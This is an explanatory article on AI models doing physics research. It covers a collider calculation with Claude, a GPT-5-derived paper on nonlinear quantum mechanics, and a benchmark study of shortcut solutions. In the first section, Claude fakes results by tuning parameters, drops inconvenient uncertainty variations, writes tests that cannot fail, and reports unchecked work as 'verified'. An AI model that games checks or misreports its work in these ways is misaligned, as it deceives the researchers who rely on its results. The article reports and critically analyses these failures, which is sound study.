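The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he questioned a term containing ln 3 that seemed wrong. Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Schwartz does not say which equation the term was in or what agreement it preserved. A misplaced ln 3 is easy to hide in this calculation because multiplying c by 3 adds ln 3 to every ln c. Changing the definition of c or one of the energy scales can remove the term from one line, but creates an inconsistency elsewhere.

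Claude's reply is weak evidence by itself. A model that tends to agree with its user may confess to a fault it doesn't have, and Schwartz found that Claude, if pressed for long enough, would give the answer he seemed to want. His further reading is better evidence, because he found that Claude had been changing parameters throughout the work to make plots match the expected curve, instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatches. He does not list the parameters. He writes that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". His inspection supports the claim that Claude faked results, but the drafts don't show what, if anything, Claude hoped.

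Claude corrected these faults and found no others when Schwartz asked it to search again. He then asked for a plot of the final curve with an uncertainty band, which estimates the effect of the terms that the calculation leaves out. Physicists estimate this effect by varying the energies at which they evaluate the hard, jet and soft functions and seeing how far the curve moves, since an exact result would not depend on these energies. Schwartz had asked for all three variations, but Claude left out the hard ones because they were too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

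Claude adjusted the results to look the way good results usually do, with a smooth line inside a narrow band. It was free to choose which variations to include only because nobody was checking. Leaving out the largest variation makes the theory look more precise than it is, which the band is meant to prevent. Schwartz doesn't describe how he found out, except to remark that the plots were too good.

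In the published version, the band covers 495 combinations of settings, with the hard scale ranging from half to twice the collision energy. Near the shoulder, the band extends 15–20% in either direction. Schwartz notes that the correct plot looks similar to the faked one, so a reader who saw only the faked plot could not have told by eye that it was wrong.

### Tests that could not fail

Schwartz also asked Claude to verify that the resummed formulas reproduced the known result when expanded to a fixed order in α_s. Claude repeatedly wrote documents that reported success but contained coefficients that did not appear in the paper. One document described its coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" a standard consistency condition. Because Claude had chosen those coefficients to make the condition hold, the fact that it held gave no information about the physics. Schwartz exposed the problem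 when he objected that the documents did not match the paper.

A similar fault got into the computer code. Claude had a detailed guide to a resummation formula but replaced the formula with a simpler one, which it later summarised as

NLL = Singular × Sudakov

"Singular" is the part of the second-order result that contains the large logarithms, and "Sudakov" is the suppression that resummation produces. A standard test sets all the energy scales equal, which switches resummation off, and the resummed result should then equal Singular. This test is hard to pass when a program builds its result from the hard, jet and soft functions, because their separate logarithms have to recombine correctly. Claude's program instead took Singular as an input and multiplied it by Sudakov. Switching resummation off set Sudakov to 1, so the program passed by returning its own input. Claude wrote that it had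 "cheated" only after hours of debugging.

The correct formula is the height of the step multiplied by 1 − R, where R falls to zero at the shoulder, so the resummed part joins the first-order curve there. The product in Claude's code would instead fall to zero at that point, because the suppression shrinks faster than the logarithms grow. Checking the curve's value at the shoulder would therefore have distinguished the two formulas, which the test with equal scales could not do.

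### A formula from a different problem

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which Claude had carried over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong.

He does not name the other system, but his paper points to a likely one. In 2022 he and two colleagues derived factorization formulas for the shoulders of thrust and heavy jet mass, two other measures of an event's shape, and reviewing their paper was among the first tasks in Claude's plan. The 2022 formulas contain the *inclusive* jet function, which depends on the total mass of the particles in a jet. A jet gains mass when it splits in any direction, but the C-parameter near its shoulder responds only to the part of the splitting that leaves the plane of the event. The inclusive function depends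 on the wrong quantity for the C-parameter, because a jet that splits within the plane gains mass without changing C.

Physicists often have good reason to reuse factorization formulas. *Heavy Jet Mass in Hadronic Higgs Decays* (July 2026) extends the shoulder formula for heavy jet mass from electron-positron collisions to decays of the Higgs boson. It keeps the inclusive jet function because the measured quantity is still heavy jet mass. The three jets arise differently, which affects the hard function. Claude's problem had the same three jets but a different measured quantity, so the hard function could stay but the jet and soft functions had to change.

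The soft function had a related fault. The draft asserted, without a derivation, that a soft gluon of energy ω raises C in proportion to ω/Q, where Q is the collision energy. When Schwartz told Claude to start again from first principles, it found that the effect is quadratic in the momentum perpendicular to the plane. For a gluon that leaves the plane at an angle ψ, the paper gives

C − 3/4 = (3/2)(ω/Q) sin² ψ

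which is zero for a gluon within the plane. The mistake was easy to overlook because the effect is still proportional to ω for any one direction, so rough estimates of the soft energy scale come out the same. The target seems to have been the usual form of such a term, since soft gluons do enter the formulas for thrust and heavy jet mass linearly. The free choice was the dependence on direction, which nobody had calculated. GPT eventually solved the integral that followed from the corrected formula, and Claude put the solution into the paper.

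Claude had not derived the jet function, the part of the formula for the jets, but it was able to once Schwartz told it that this part was wrong and that it should "derive and calculate a new jet function from first principles". It then recalculated what depended on the function.

### Why the simulation did not expose the wrong formula

Some comparisons with EVENT2 do not involve the factorization formula. Below the shoulder, the first-order curve follows from an exact expression that two other physicists published in 2003. The simulation should match that curve even if the treatment of the region above the shoulder is wrong.

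The comparison above the shoulder tests two numbers, the coefficients of ln² c and ln c. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had published both in 1997, and Claude had reviewed their paper too. The coefficient of ln c depends on how fast the jet and soft functions change when one changes the energy at which one evaluates them. Physicists call these rates anomalous dimensions. Schwartz's paper gives these values, with N standing for a combination of known constants:

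| Function | Anomalous dimension |
|---|---|
| Hard | −N − 2K ln 3 |
| Three jets together | −N − 4K ln 3 |
| Soft | 2K ln 3 |

The ln 3 in the jets comes from the new derivation. A splitting of mass m at an angle φ from the plane contributes 12 sin² φ × m²/Q² to c. The average of ln(12 sin² φ) over all angles is ln 12 − 2 ln 2, which is ln 3. The inclusive jet function has no such term, and its value for the three jets is −N.

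The EVENT2 simulation tests the jet value plus twice the soft value. With the correct functions this is −N − 4K ln 3 + 4K ln 3 = −N. An inclusive jet function, which lacks the ln 3 term, would also give −N if the soft function lacked its ln 3 term, because the two errors would cancel. This shows how a wrong formula could pass the test, but Claude's may have passed for another reason, since Schwartz does not record which terms the early drafts contained.

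Renormalization-group invariance means that the final result does not depend on the arbitrary energy at which one combines the functions. This requires the hard value to equal the jet value plus the soft value, counted once. The correct functions satisfy this, since −4K ln 3 + 2K ln 3 = −2K ln 3. With the inclusive jet function, invariance would require a soft value of −2K ln 3, but matching the simulation would require a soft value of zero, so no soft function can satisfy both. The two conditions determine the right values, because they are two equations for two unknowns.

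The final step of the calculation can also hide errors. To get a curve that also works far from the shoulder, physicists add a remainder, which is the full simulated result minus the second-order part of the resummed formula. If that part is wrong, the remainder is wrong by the opposite amount, and the sum still matches the simulation at second order. The error shows up only if someone plots the remainder separately and checks whether it stays finite as c approaches zero. A wrong coefficient would leave a logarithm in the remainder, making it grow without limit. Schwartz's paper includes a plot of the remainder.

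The new jet function also affects the final plot less than its importance suggests. At NLL accuracy the paper sets the remaining constants in the functions to zero, so the change enters the resummed curve only through the terms with ln 3. A more accurate calculation, or a different quantity with the same kind of shoulder, would also depend on the rest of the function.

Schwartz found the wrong formula by reviewing the draft. He then had Claude run the standard tests, including renormalization-group invariance and fixed-order limits, and each revealed more bugs in the equations or the code. He had to tell Claude which tests to run, but it finished each in about five minutes. He would expect a student who did not know the method to need two weeks.

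### When three models agree

Schwartz also told Claude to write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, and had GPT and Gemini check the result. The models caught errors in each other's work, and he treated agreement among all three as a good sign. But when he went through the calculations himself, he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms.

One of these involved MS-bar subtraction, a standard method in quantum field theory for removing infinite terms from a calculation, along with certain constants such as log(4π). None of the three models seemed to apply the method correctly, and none could explain a log(4π) left over in the result.

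The models' agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models overlooks a particular error one time in five. If their failures are unrelated, all three overlook it less than 1% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, such as a convention that textbooks explain badly, all three could overlook it as much as 20% of the time. The models in this case were probably trained on much of the same literature. GPT and Gemini were also given Claude's worked solution, which is easier to accept than to reproduce. Calculating the result from the problem statement alone would have been a better test.

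His other safeguards were instructions. In Claude's standing instructions file, he banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" as ways to skip steps, and told the model to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. He says these helped a little but not enough, because Claude still wrote "verified" about things it had not checked. It also tended to stop after finding one error, so he kept asking it to check again until it found nothing new. Repeated checking finds more errors, but a final check that finds none is weak evidence that the work is correct. Shortly before it produced the false uncertainty band, Claude had reported that no mistakes remained, although the factorization formula was still wrong.

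### A factor of two in the published paper

After about a week of corrections, Schwartz was satisfied with the results, and he takes full responsibility for the paper. The version dated 7 January 2026 nevertheless contains a short derivation whose last line is correct but does not follow from the lines before it.

The coefficient of ln² c should be K, the value from 1997. The calculation begins with terms of the form (ln c)/c, where the jets contribute 4K to the coefficient and the soft function contributes −4K. These add up to 0, but the paper's next equation has −8K. Integrating (ln c)/c gives half of ln² c, so −8K becomes −4K, which matches the paper. Substituting −4K into the formula for the curve changes the sign and halves the number again, which gives 2K, but the paper has K.

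The soft contribution should have been −8. The sum is then −4, integration gives −2, and the last step gives K. Renormalization-group invariance requires this value, and the appendix of formulas for practical use contains its equivalent, so the error may not have affected the plotted curves. A separate appendix that calculates the soft function directly has −4.

A comparison with EVENT2 cannot detect the problem, because it tests only the last line. The printed equations do not show whether the mismatch is a copying mistake in a correct calculation or whether someone adjusted the last line to match the known answer. Either way, a reader who took the soft function from the incorrect appendix and applied it to a new quantity would start with a leading logarithm half the correct size.

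The paper also gives a wrong reason for a correct term. In several places it attributes the soft function's ln 3 to the geometry of the jets, saying that a product of two jet directions equals 3. For jets at 120 degrees, that product is 1 − cos 120° = 3/2, the value the appendix uses.

### A tenfold speed-up, by one physicist's estimate

Schwartz calls the paper a valuable contribution and says it may be the most important he has written, more for its method than its physics. He puts Claude Opus 4.5 at the level of a second-year graduate student. He estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with such a student, and three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. It took two weeks, and he says his research has become ten times faster. That figure is near the upper end of the roughly 6- to 11-fold speedup implied by his estimate for working alone.

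He also compares Claude's failures with a student's. He would have had to check every step of a student's first project too, but a student would never have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. A student's slow progress and visible confusion help a supervisor see which parts need attention, whereas Claude's drafts looked as finished where they were wrong as where they were right.

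This is one expert's report on one project with one model. Schwartz selected the failures as highlights from 270 sessions, so they do not show how often Claude adjusts results. Anthropic published the account and sells the model, so readers should be cautious about the speed-up, which had no control. There is less reason to doubt the failures, since they reflect badly on the company's product. Schwartz was also unusually well placed to supervise the project because he had helped write the earlier work on this kind of shoulder. Someone without that background could easily have accepted the first factorization formula.

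According to *Some HEP-TH News*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, people at Anthropic had a newer Claude model calculate a particle-scattering formula at nine loops, a very high order of approximation. They gave it a one-sentence problem and then little more than instructions to keep going. On 1 September 2026 they sent the result to the physicist Lance Dixon, who already had techniques for validating it. The post describes the work as a very complex application of known methods, with no new ones.

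Schwartz wrote a second guest post on the subject on 1 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's report on the post, *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, he recalls Claude in December 2025 as a strong graduate student at 20 times the speed, whom he had to pull back from dead ends. He still finds that Claude claims success too early. He has since moved to problems that suit the model better, and built a toolkit for exact calculations with it. One part of the toolkit finds closed formulas for integrals in particle physics. *BootLoops* (2026) describes these formulas as "hard to produce and easy to check", because a separate numerical method can usually evaluate the same integral to any precision needed. The C-parameter project had no such test for its factorization formula.

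NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports that his advice to other researchers includes inspecting every plot. That would catch many mistakes, but not the uncertainty band of December 2025, which looked much like the correct one. He and Claude have used the new toolkit to produce 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. He wrote in the October post that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends simply to agree with them in unfamiliar ones.

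## A published GPT-5 criterion that gave the right verdict for the wrong reason

Claude took its C-parameter formula from a problem with a different measured quantity. A paper built on an idea from GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, has a similar mismatch. Its equation is correct but tests for a different property from the one the paper is about. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published the paper, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, in *Physics Letters B* in late 2025. It derives a condition that a modified quantum theory must satisfy to agree with relativity, and concludes that nonlinear theories violate it.

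Hsu announced the paper in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, calling it, as far as he knew, the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. The paper's acknowledgements credit the models mainly with checking results, formatting and exploring related work, so readers of the journal article alone would not learn where the idea came from.

### Why nonlinear quantum mechanics is in trouble

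A quantum state |ψ⟩ changes in time according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and H, the Hamiltonian, is the operator that drives the change. H is the same whatever the state is. This makes the equation linear, which means that the sum of two solutions is also a solution. In 1989 Steven Weinberg asked whether nature obeys this rule exactly, and worked out alternatives in which H depends on the state. A simple example adds the term λ⟨Z⟩Z. Here Z is a particle's spin along the vertical axis, which a measurement finds to be +1 or −1, ⟨Z⟩ is the average result expected in the current state, and λ sets the strength of the effect.

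Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski independently found that such terms could allow signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of particles whose spins are entangled so that measurements along the same axis always give opposite results. Bob's particles obey the extra term λ⟨Z⟩Z. If Alice does nothing, ⟨Z⟩ is zero for each of Bob's particles, so the term vanishes and a measurement along the horizontal y axis gives +1 half the time.

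Now suppose Alice measures her particles along an axis tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, towards x. Each of Bob's spins then points one way or the other along that axis, with ⟨Z⟩ equal to +0.71 for half of them and −0.71 for the rest. The extra term turns each spin about the vertical axis at a rate proportional to its ⟨Z⟩, so the two groups turn in opposite directions. Because they started in opposite directions, a quarter turn swings both towards +y. If Bob then measures along y, he gets +1 with probability (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 85%. With enough pairs, he can tell whether Alice measured her particles, however far away she is.

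In ordinary quantum mechanics, Bob cannot detect Alice's measurement because it does not change his density matrix, which determines the probabilities of all his results. *No-faster-than-light-signaling implies linear evolutions* (Bassi and Hejazi, 2014) reviews Gisin's general argument that the density matrix must evolve linearly if faster-than-light signals are impossible.

The argument assumes that Alice's measurement changes Bob's state immediately. Polchinski (1991) found that forbidding faster-than-light signals leads instead to communication between different branches of the wave function. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, propose a nonlinear theory in which a measurement affects only the region that light from it can reach, and argue that this prevents such signals. Gisin and Polchinski's result therefore leaves some room for nonlinear theories,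 but any test meant to capture it has to account for entanglement and measurement.

### The Tomonaga-Schwinger condition

On his podcast, Hsu says he was testing GPT-5 on a ten-year-old paper of his, which argued that nonlinear terms instantly entangle distant quantum fields. The model summarised the paper well, then offered to sketch another calculation to show why a nonlinear theory "cannot remain foliation independent without collapsing back to linear dynamics". GPT-5 stated this conclusion before doing the calculation, and the paper Hsu had given it suggested the same conclusion.

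A foliation is a way of slicing spacetime into successive moments. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so they slice it differently, and relativity requires their predictions to agree. In the 1940s Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger wrote quantum field theory in a form that lets a slice move forward at one place at a time:

iħ δ|Ψ⟩/δσ(x) = H(x)|Ψ⟩

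The left side contains the change in the state when the slice advances slightly at the point x, and H(x) is the part of the Hamiltonian belonging to that point. If x and y are too far apart for light to travel between them, it must not matter which of the two advances first:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)]|Ψ⟩ = 0

In an ordinary linear theory, the Tomonaga-Schwinger integrability condition requires the Hamiltonian density H to satisfy [H(x), H(y)] = 0 at spacelike-separated points x and y. The bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of A and B makes no difference. The condition holds because of microcausality, the rule that operators at spacelike-separated points always commute.

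GPT-5 added a state-dependent term N to the Hamiltonian at each point and obtained

[H(x), N_y] + [N_x, H(y)] + [N_x, N_y] + iħ(δ_yN_x − δ_xN_y) = 0

Here δ_yN_x is the change in the extra term at x when the slice advances at y. It appears because N depends on the state, which changes when the slice advances. The equation follows from the definitions. Hsu also checked it by composing two small advances in either order, but that check repeats the original derivation in another form, so it could not show whether the condition was the right one.

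### Separating nonlinear from nonlocal

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argues in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the condition tests whether a Hamiltonian is local, regardless of whether it is nonlinear. A Hamiltonian is local if the part for each point involves only quantities at that point. Oppenheim uses pairs of linear and nonlinear field theories, but two spins are enough to show the problem.

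Alice's spin sits in an ordinary magnetic field, which adds μX_A to the Hamiltonian. X, Y and Z are the spin components along three perpendicular axes, and the subscripts A and B stand for Alice and Bob. The table shows what happens when one of four terms acts on Bob's spin.

| Term acting on Bob's spin | Nonlinear? | Nonlocal? | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| λZ_B | No | No | 0 |
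| λZ_A Z_B | No | Yes | 2iλμ Y_A Z_B |
| λ⟨Z_B⟩Z_B | Yes | No | 0 |
| λ⟨Z_A⟩Z_B | Yes | Yes | 2iλμ⟨Y_A⟩Z_B |

For λZ_A Z_B, the nonzero result comes from the commutator [Z_A, X_A] = 2iY_A. For λ⟨Z_A⟩Z_B, the commutators vanish, but advancing the slice at Alice's position lets the magnetic field turn her spin, which changes ⟨Z_A⟩ at the rate 2μ⟨Y_A⟩/ħ. Multiplying this rate by iħλZ_B gives the last entry. The two nonzero entries are the same except that the nonlinear case has the average of Y_A in place of Y_A. Both fail because what happens to Bob's spin depends directly on Alice's.

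The term λ⟨Z_B⟩Z_B is nonlinear but satisfies the condition, and it is the term that allowed Alice to signal to Bob in the example above. Local nonlinear theories predate this objection. Kibble (1978), in *Relativistic Models of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, studied relativistic theories whose parameters depend on averages of local functions of the fields.

In a separate analysis, *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri points out that the condition detects nonlocality in two ways. The commutators detect operators that act across space, while the δN terms detect distant influences in a state-dependent coefficient, such as ⟨Z_A⟩. Since the δN terms exist only in nonlinear theories, Oppenheim somewhat overstates his case when he calls the condition insensitive to nonlinearity, though he is right that nonlinearity alone does not make a theory fail. Kajuri thinks the condition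 could still help rule out theories whose nonlocality is hidden in a coefficient.

A more precise measurement can test a formula for the fine-structure constant, but not the algebraic agreement that Hsu's condition offers. A theory either passes or fails the condition, and a useless condition that every theory failed would also agree with the expectation that nonlinear theories fail. Testing more theories that are both nonlinear and nonlocal would not show which property matters. That requires testing a theory with only one of the two properties, such as λZ_A Z_B or λ⟨Z_B⟩Z_B.

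### How the paper still reached the expected verdict

Hsu tried a local nonlinear theory, the field version of λ⟨Z_B⟩Z_B, and found that it satisfies the condition if microcausality holds. This result conflicted with the conclusion GPT-5 had stated in advance. Hsu then argues that microcausality breaks down in nonlinear theories, so the local theory fails after all.

The argument starts from how operators change over time. In ordinary quantum mechanics, an operator A becomes U†AU, where U is a unitary operator (one that preserves total probability) and U† is its inverse. The same U applies to every state, so operators that commute continue to do so. In a nonlinear theory, U depends on the state, and Hsu concludes that the operators are no longer guaranteed to commute. But they might still commute, so this does not show that microcausality fails. Kajuri called Hsu's step inconclusive and possibly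 wrong, and was unsure whether the AI was to blame.

Lajos Diósi (2026) later published a direct rebuttal, *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, which shows that a local nonlinear theory satisfies the Tomonaga-Schwinger condition. The operators at x and y commute, so advancing the slice at y does not change the average of an operator at x, and the δN terms vanish.

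Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, also explains why the operators go on commuting. Once the initial state is chosen, ⟨O⟩ is just a number that varies with time, and the Hamiltonian is an ordinary time-dependent one with a unitary U. For any two operators A and B,

[U†AU, U†BU] = U†[A, B]U

so if A and B commute at the start, they commute later. A different initial state gives a different U, but the identity holds for each one. Diósi works this out explicitly for a spin that turns at a rate proportional to one of its own averages.

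Hsu also supports his claim that microcausality breaks down by citing his older result that nonlinear terms instantly entangle distant fields. According to Diósi's comment, that result used a nonlocal term. A local term cannot entangle two unentangled spins, because each spin's evolution depends only on its own state. The paper thus applies a result from a nonlocal theory to a local one, and its condition also fails to distinguish between the two kinds of theory.

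The paper's verdict is broadly right, because Gisin and Polchinski's argument shows that local nonlinear theories conflict with relativity. But Diósi's analysis refutes the paper's specific claim that the predictions of these theories depend on how one slices spacetime. Oppenheim describes the conflict as a violation of Lorentz invariance, the central symmetry of relativity. Diósi maintains instead that the evolution in such a theory respects relativity, and that the conflict arises only when someone measures one of two entangled systems and the state collapses.

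### Hsu's replies and the Kaplan-Rajendran model

On the podcast, which he recorded after the paper was accepted, Hsu calls the condition necessary but not sufficient. A theory that fails it is in serious trouble, but one that passes may have other faults. This is a fair defence of the equation, since a useful test need not catch every bad theory. It does not justify the paper's general conclusion about nonlinear theories. For local theories, that conclusion depends on the microcausality argument.

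Hsu's stronger reply concerns a model that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed in 2021 to avoid faster-than-light signals. In their model, the extra term at x depends on averages taken only over the past light cone of x, the region from which light could have reached it. A referee asked Hsu to test the model. GPT-5 found that the past light cones of x and y overlap, so δ_yN_x is not zero and Kaplan and Rajendran's model fails the condition. Oppenheim wrote that the paper had not seriously engaged with the model. In a comment on Oppenheim's post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu pointed to the failed test and suggested that the conditions might be "more powerful than you think".

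Kajuri considered this potentially the paper's most important result, because he knew of no published demonstration that the model breaks causality. Oppenheim accepts the calculation but attributes the failure to nonlocality. He adds that Gisin and Polchinski's signalling argument rules the model out anyway, because Alice's and Bob's evolution still depends on the state. That argument may not rule it out, however, because it normally relies on collapse, which Kajuri says Kaplan and Rajendran also remove.

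The calculation also depends on what the average of an earlier quantity means. Hsu evaluates it using the state on the current slice, so it changes as the slice advances. If it were the average at the time of the earlier event, advancing the slice could not change it, so the δN terms would vanish and the model would seem to pass the test. Neither Oppenheim's reply nor Diósi's comment discusses this choice, so the failed test is weak evidence against the model until someone justifies Hsu's reading.

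Kajuri also objected to the whole approach. In the 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that, with more than one dimension of space, even the simplest quantum field generally has no unitary evolution between arbitrary slices in the usual space of states. Hsu answered that their result concerns large changes of slice, whereas his condition concerns infinitesimal ones. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle Kajuri's question of whether the Tomonaga-Schwinger equation can be made mathematically rigorous.

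### What the models said about the paper

Hsu had other models, including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, check every equation and reasoning step in GPT-5's work for errors. Both at first got the Kaplan-Rajendran calculation wrong, then agreed with GPT-5's answer after several rounds. Hsu regards such agreement as a fairly good sign and its absence as a strong warning. For example, the models had never agreed on an earlier suggestion from another branch of field theory, and he eventually judged it wrong. But a model can confirm every line of the derivation without checking whether the condition tests for nonlinearity.

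Oppenheim later asked newer models to assess the finished paper. According to his post, Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough, then reversed its opinion as soon as he mentioned the work of Gisin and Polchinski. GPT-5.1 correctly judged that the paper made no new contribution. When he asked whether a language model had written it, GPT-5.1 said one obviously had and listed telltale passages, but did not mention that the acknowledgements disclose the use of AI. Neither model noticed that the condition did not test for the intended property.

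Oppenheim's reply reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.5. All three models identified the flaw only after explicit prompting. GPT-5.1 then responded that his analysis had "landed on the crux of the issue". That agreement adds little support to his objection, given how readily Gemini had changed its answer. His test was also informal. He does not give the exact prompts or the number of runs, and the models date from late 2025.

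The problem also got through the journal's review process, and Oppenheim missed it at first. In his original post, he complained that the paper answered a question settled 35 years earlier, but said he had no reason to think it was wrong. He added the objection about locality in an update on 7 December 2025, after looking more closely at which theories the condition excluded.

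## Correct answers without derivations in benchmark tests

The collider calculation and the paper on quantum mechanics are single cases, so they cannot show how often language models give correct answers without deriving them. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, can give a rough idea. A model's score is usually the percentage of its final answers that match the known ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) examines how eleven models reached their answers to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The team works at Alibaba, which makes one of the models.

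### What counts as solution hacking

*Solution hacking* means reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. Ren and colleagues don't require a model to follow the reference solution. It can use any method that experts in the field would accept for that problem. To decide whether a solution is a hack, they ask three questions:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step? Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
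- Does it avoid the skill that the problem tests? An unusual method that still uses the skill is not a hack.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another:

| Hack | Legitimate use |
|---|---|
| Recalling or guessing an answer and checking it against conditions that other answers also meet | Testing candidates where experts accept that method and the test is conclusive |
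| Asserting a formula as "known" at the step where the problem asks for its derivation | Citing an established theorem as an input and applying it correctly |
| Inferring a general rule from a few cases | Covering every case, or proving the rule |
| Searching numerically where the problem expects an analytical derivation | Using numbers to check a result after deriving it |
| Silently dropping a stated condition and solving the easier problem | Stating and justifying an approximation that the problem allows |

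In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed the 81%, but did not calculate the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. A sound solution to a similar problem also tried candidates, but only after using the data to derive an equation that any candidate had to satisfy.

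Ren and colleagues sort hacks into five strategies and a category for the rest. The table shows each category's share of the hacks their automatic judge found in each subject.

| Strategy | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Homes in on the answer by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates and stops at one that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
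| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Posits a formula, then fits or checks its constants | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it is consistent | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | Includes replacing the problem with a simpler one | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

About 66% of the physics hacks were *formula guessing*, in which a model recalls a formula or picks a plausible one instead of deriving it. Searches were rare in physics, probably because candidate answers to physics problems can seldom be tested quickly.

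The shares are rough because the physics column covers only 139 hacks and because it is harder to say which shortcut a model took than whether it took one. An early version of the judge and a human expert flagged the same 67 solutions but chose the same category for only 32.

### A hanging rope and six primes

One of the physics problems asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length, which would shrink to a point if nothing pulled on it. The rope hangs in a parabola, unlike an ordinary chain, which hangs in a curve called a catenary.

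The derivation is short. Let u label the pieces of the rope by mass, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, and let x and y be the horizontal and vertical position of each piece. Because the natural length is zero, the tension is proportional to the local stretch, and it pulls along the rope. Its horizontal and vertical parts are therefore k dx/du and k dy/du, where k is the rope's stiffness. A piece stays at rest if the tension on its two ends balances its weight, which requires

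k d²x/du² = 0 and k d²y/du² = W

where W is the weight of the whole rope. The horizontal equation makes x increase steadily with u, and the vertical equation makes y a quadratic function of u. So y is also a quadratic function of x, which is a parabola. With a natural length above zero, the tension would no longer be proportional to dx/du and dy/du, and the same reasoning would lead to a different curve.

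The model in this example began to analyse the tension but got stuck. It then wrote "let's recall known fact", named the parabola and added "I've seen this". It gave a two-line justification, and the answer received full credit. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was designed to test the derivation from the elasticity law.

They do not quote the two lines, which determine whether the solution contains a derivation. The two balance equations above would fit into two lines, and if the model wrote those, it gave a derivation, even though it recalled the answer first. If it only observed that a parabola has its lowest point between the supports, it derived nothing, because a catenary has that property too.

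In Ren and colleagues' main example from mathematics, the model must find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers nearby for primality. It then multiplied groups of six primes until one gave the right product. They call this a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory.

Yet the product check proves the answer correct, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation and no other six primes could give the same product. Calling the solution a hack is a judgement about the skill it demonstrates, not about whether the result is right. That judgement is also debatable, since their own criteria allow a model to test candidates when the method is accepted and the test is conclusive.

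A guessed physics formula rarely gets such a decisive check. Suppose a model guesses that the elastic rope hangs in a catenary, and checks that the curve can pass through both supports and the lowest point. The guess is wrong but passes this check. If the rope sags by an eighth of its span, a catenary and a parabola through those three points differ by at most about 0.5% of the sag, which is too little to notice on a plot.

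### How often models took shortcuts

Ren and colleagues used problems at three levels of difficulty. The common problems came from textbooks and the easier part of a standard mathematics benchmark. The Olympiad-level problems came from competitions and similar collections. The hardest came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of questions written by experts. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to the common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. In physics alone, the rates were 2.0%, 15.9% and 26.9%.

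The definition of solution hacking covers only correct answers, but these percentages are shares of all solutions, right or wrong. The percentages for the two harder levels also pool all eleven models, some of them much weaker. With only the strongest current version from each family, the overall rates at those levels fall to 16.1% and 26.3%.

Hacking inflates a benchmark score more when it accounts for a larger share of the correct answers. That share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across the models. The table shows six of the models on the two harder levels.

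| Model | Correct | Correct and not flagged | Flagged share of correct answers | Flagged share of all physics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% | 11% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% | 5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% | 43% |

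GPT-5.5 has the highest ordinary score, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini score higher when only unflagged answers count. Correct hacks make up 44.1% of GPT-4.1's score, but that score is very low, so they occurred on only about 4% of the problems. Most of the model's hacks gave wrong answers.

Physics hacks by better models also usually gave wrong answers. In a separate test on hard problems, the judge flagged 10.1% of the physics solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview as hacks, but only 5.2% of those with correct answers. About one hack in seven gave the right answer. These models had to guess without seeing the target answer, but a researcher's prompt often includes it, so the benchmark figure may understate the risk in research.

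Difficulty does not fully explain the higher rates on harder sets. PHYBench, a physics benchmark that asks for formulas, is among the hardest sets in the study but had the lowest hack rate, at 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, though they did not test this separately.

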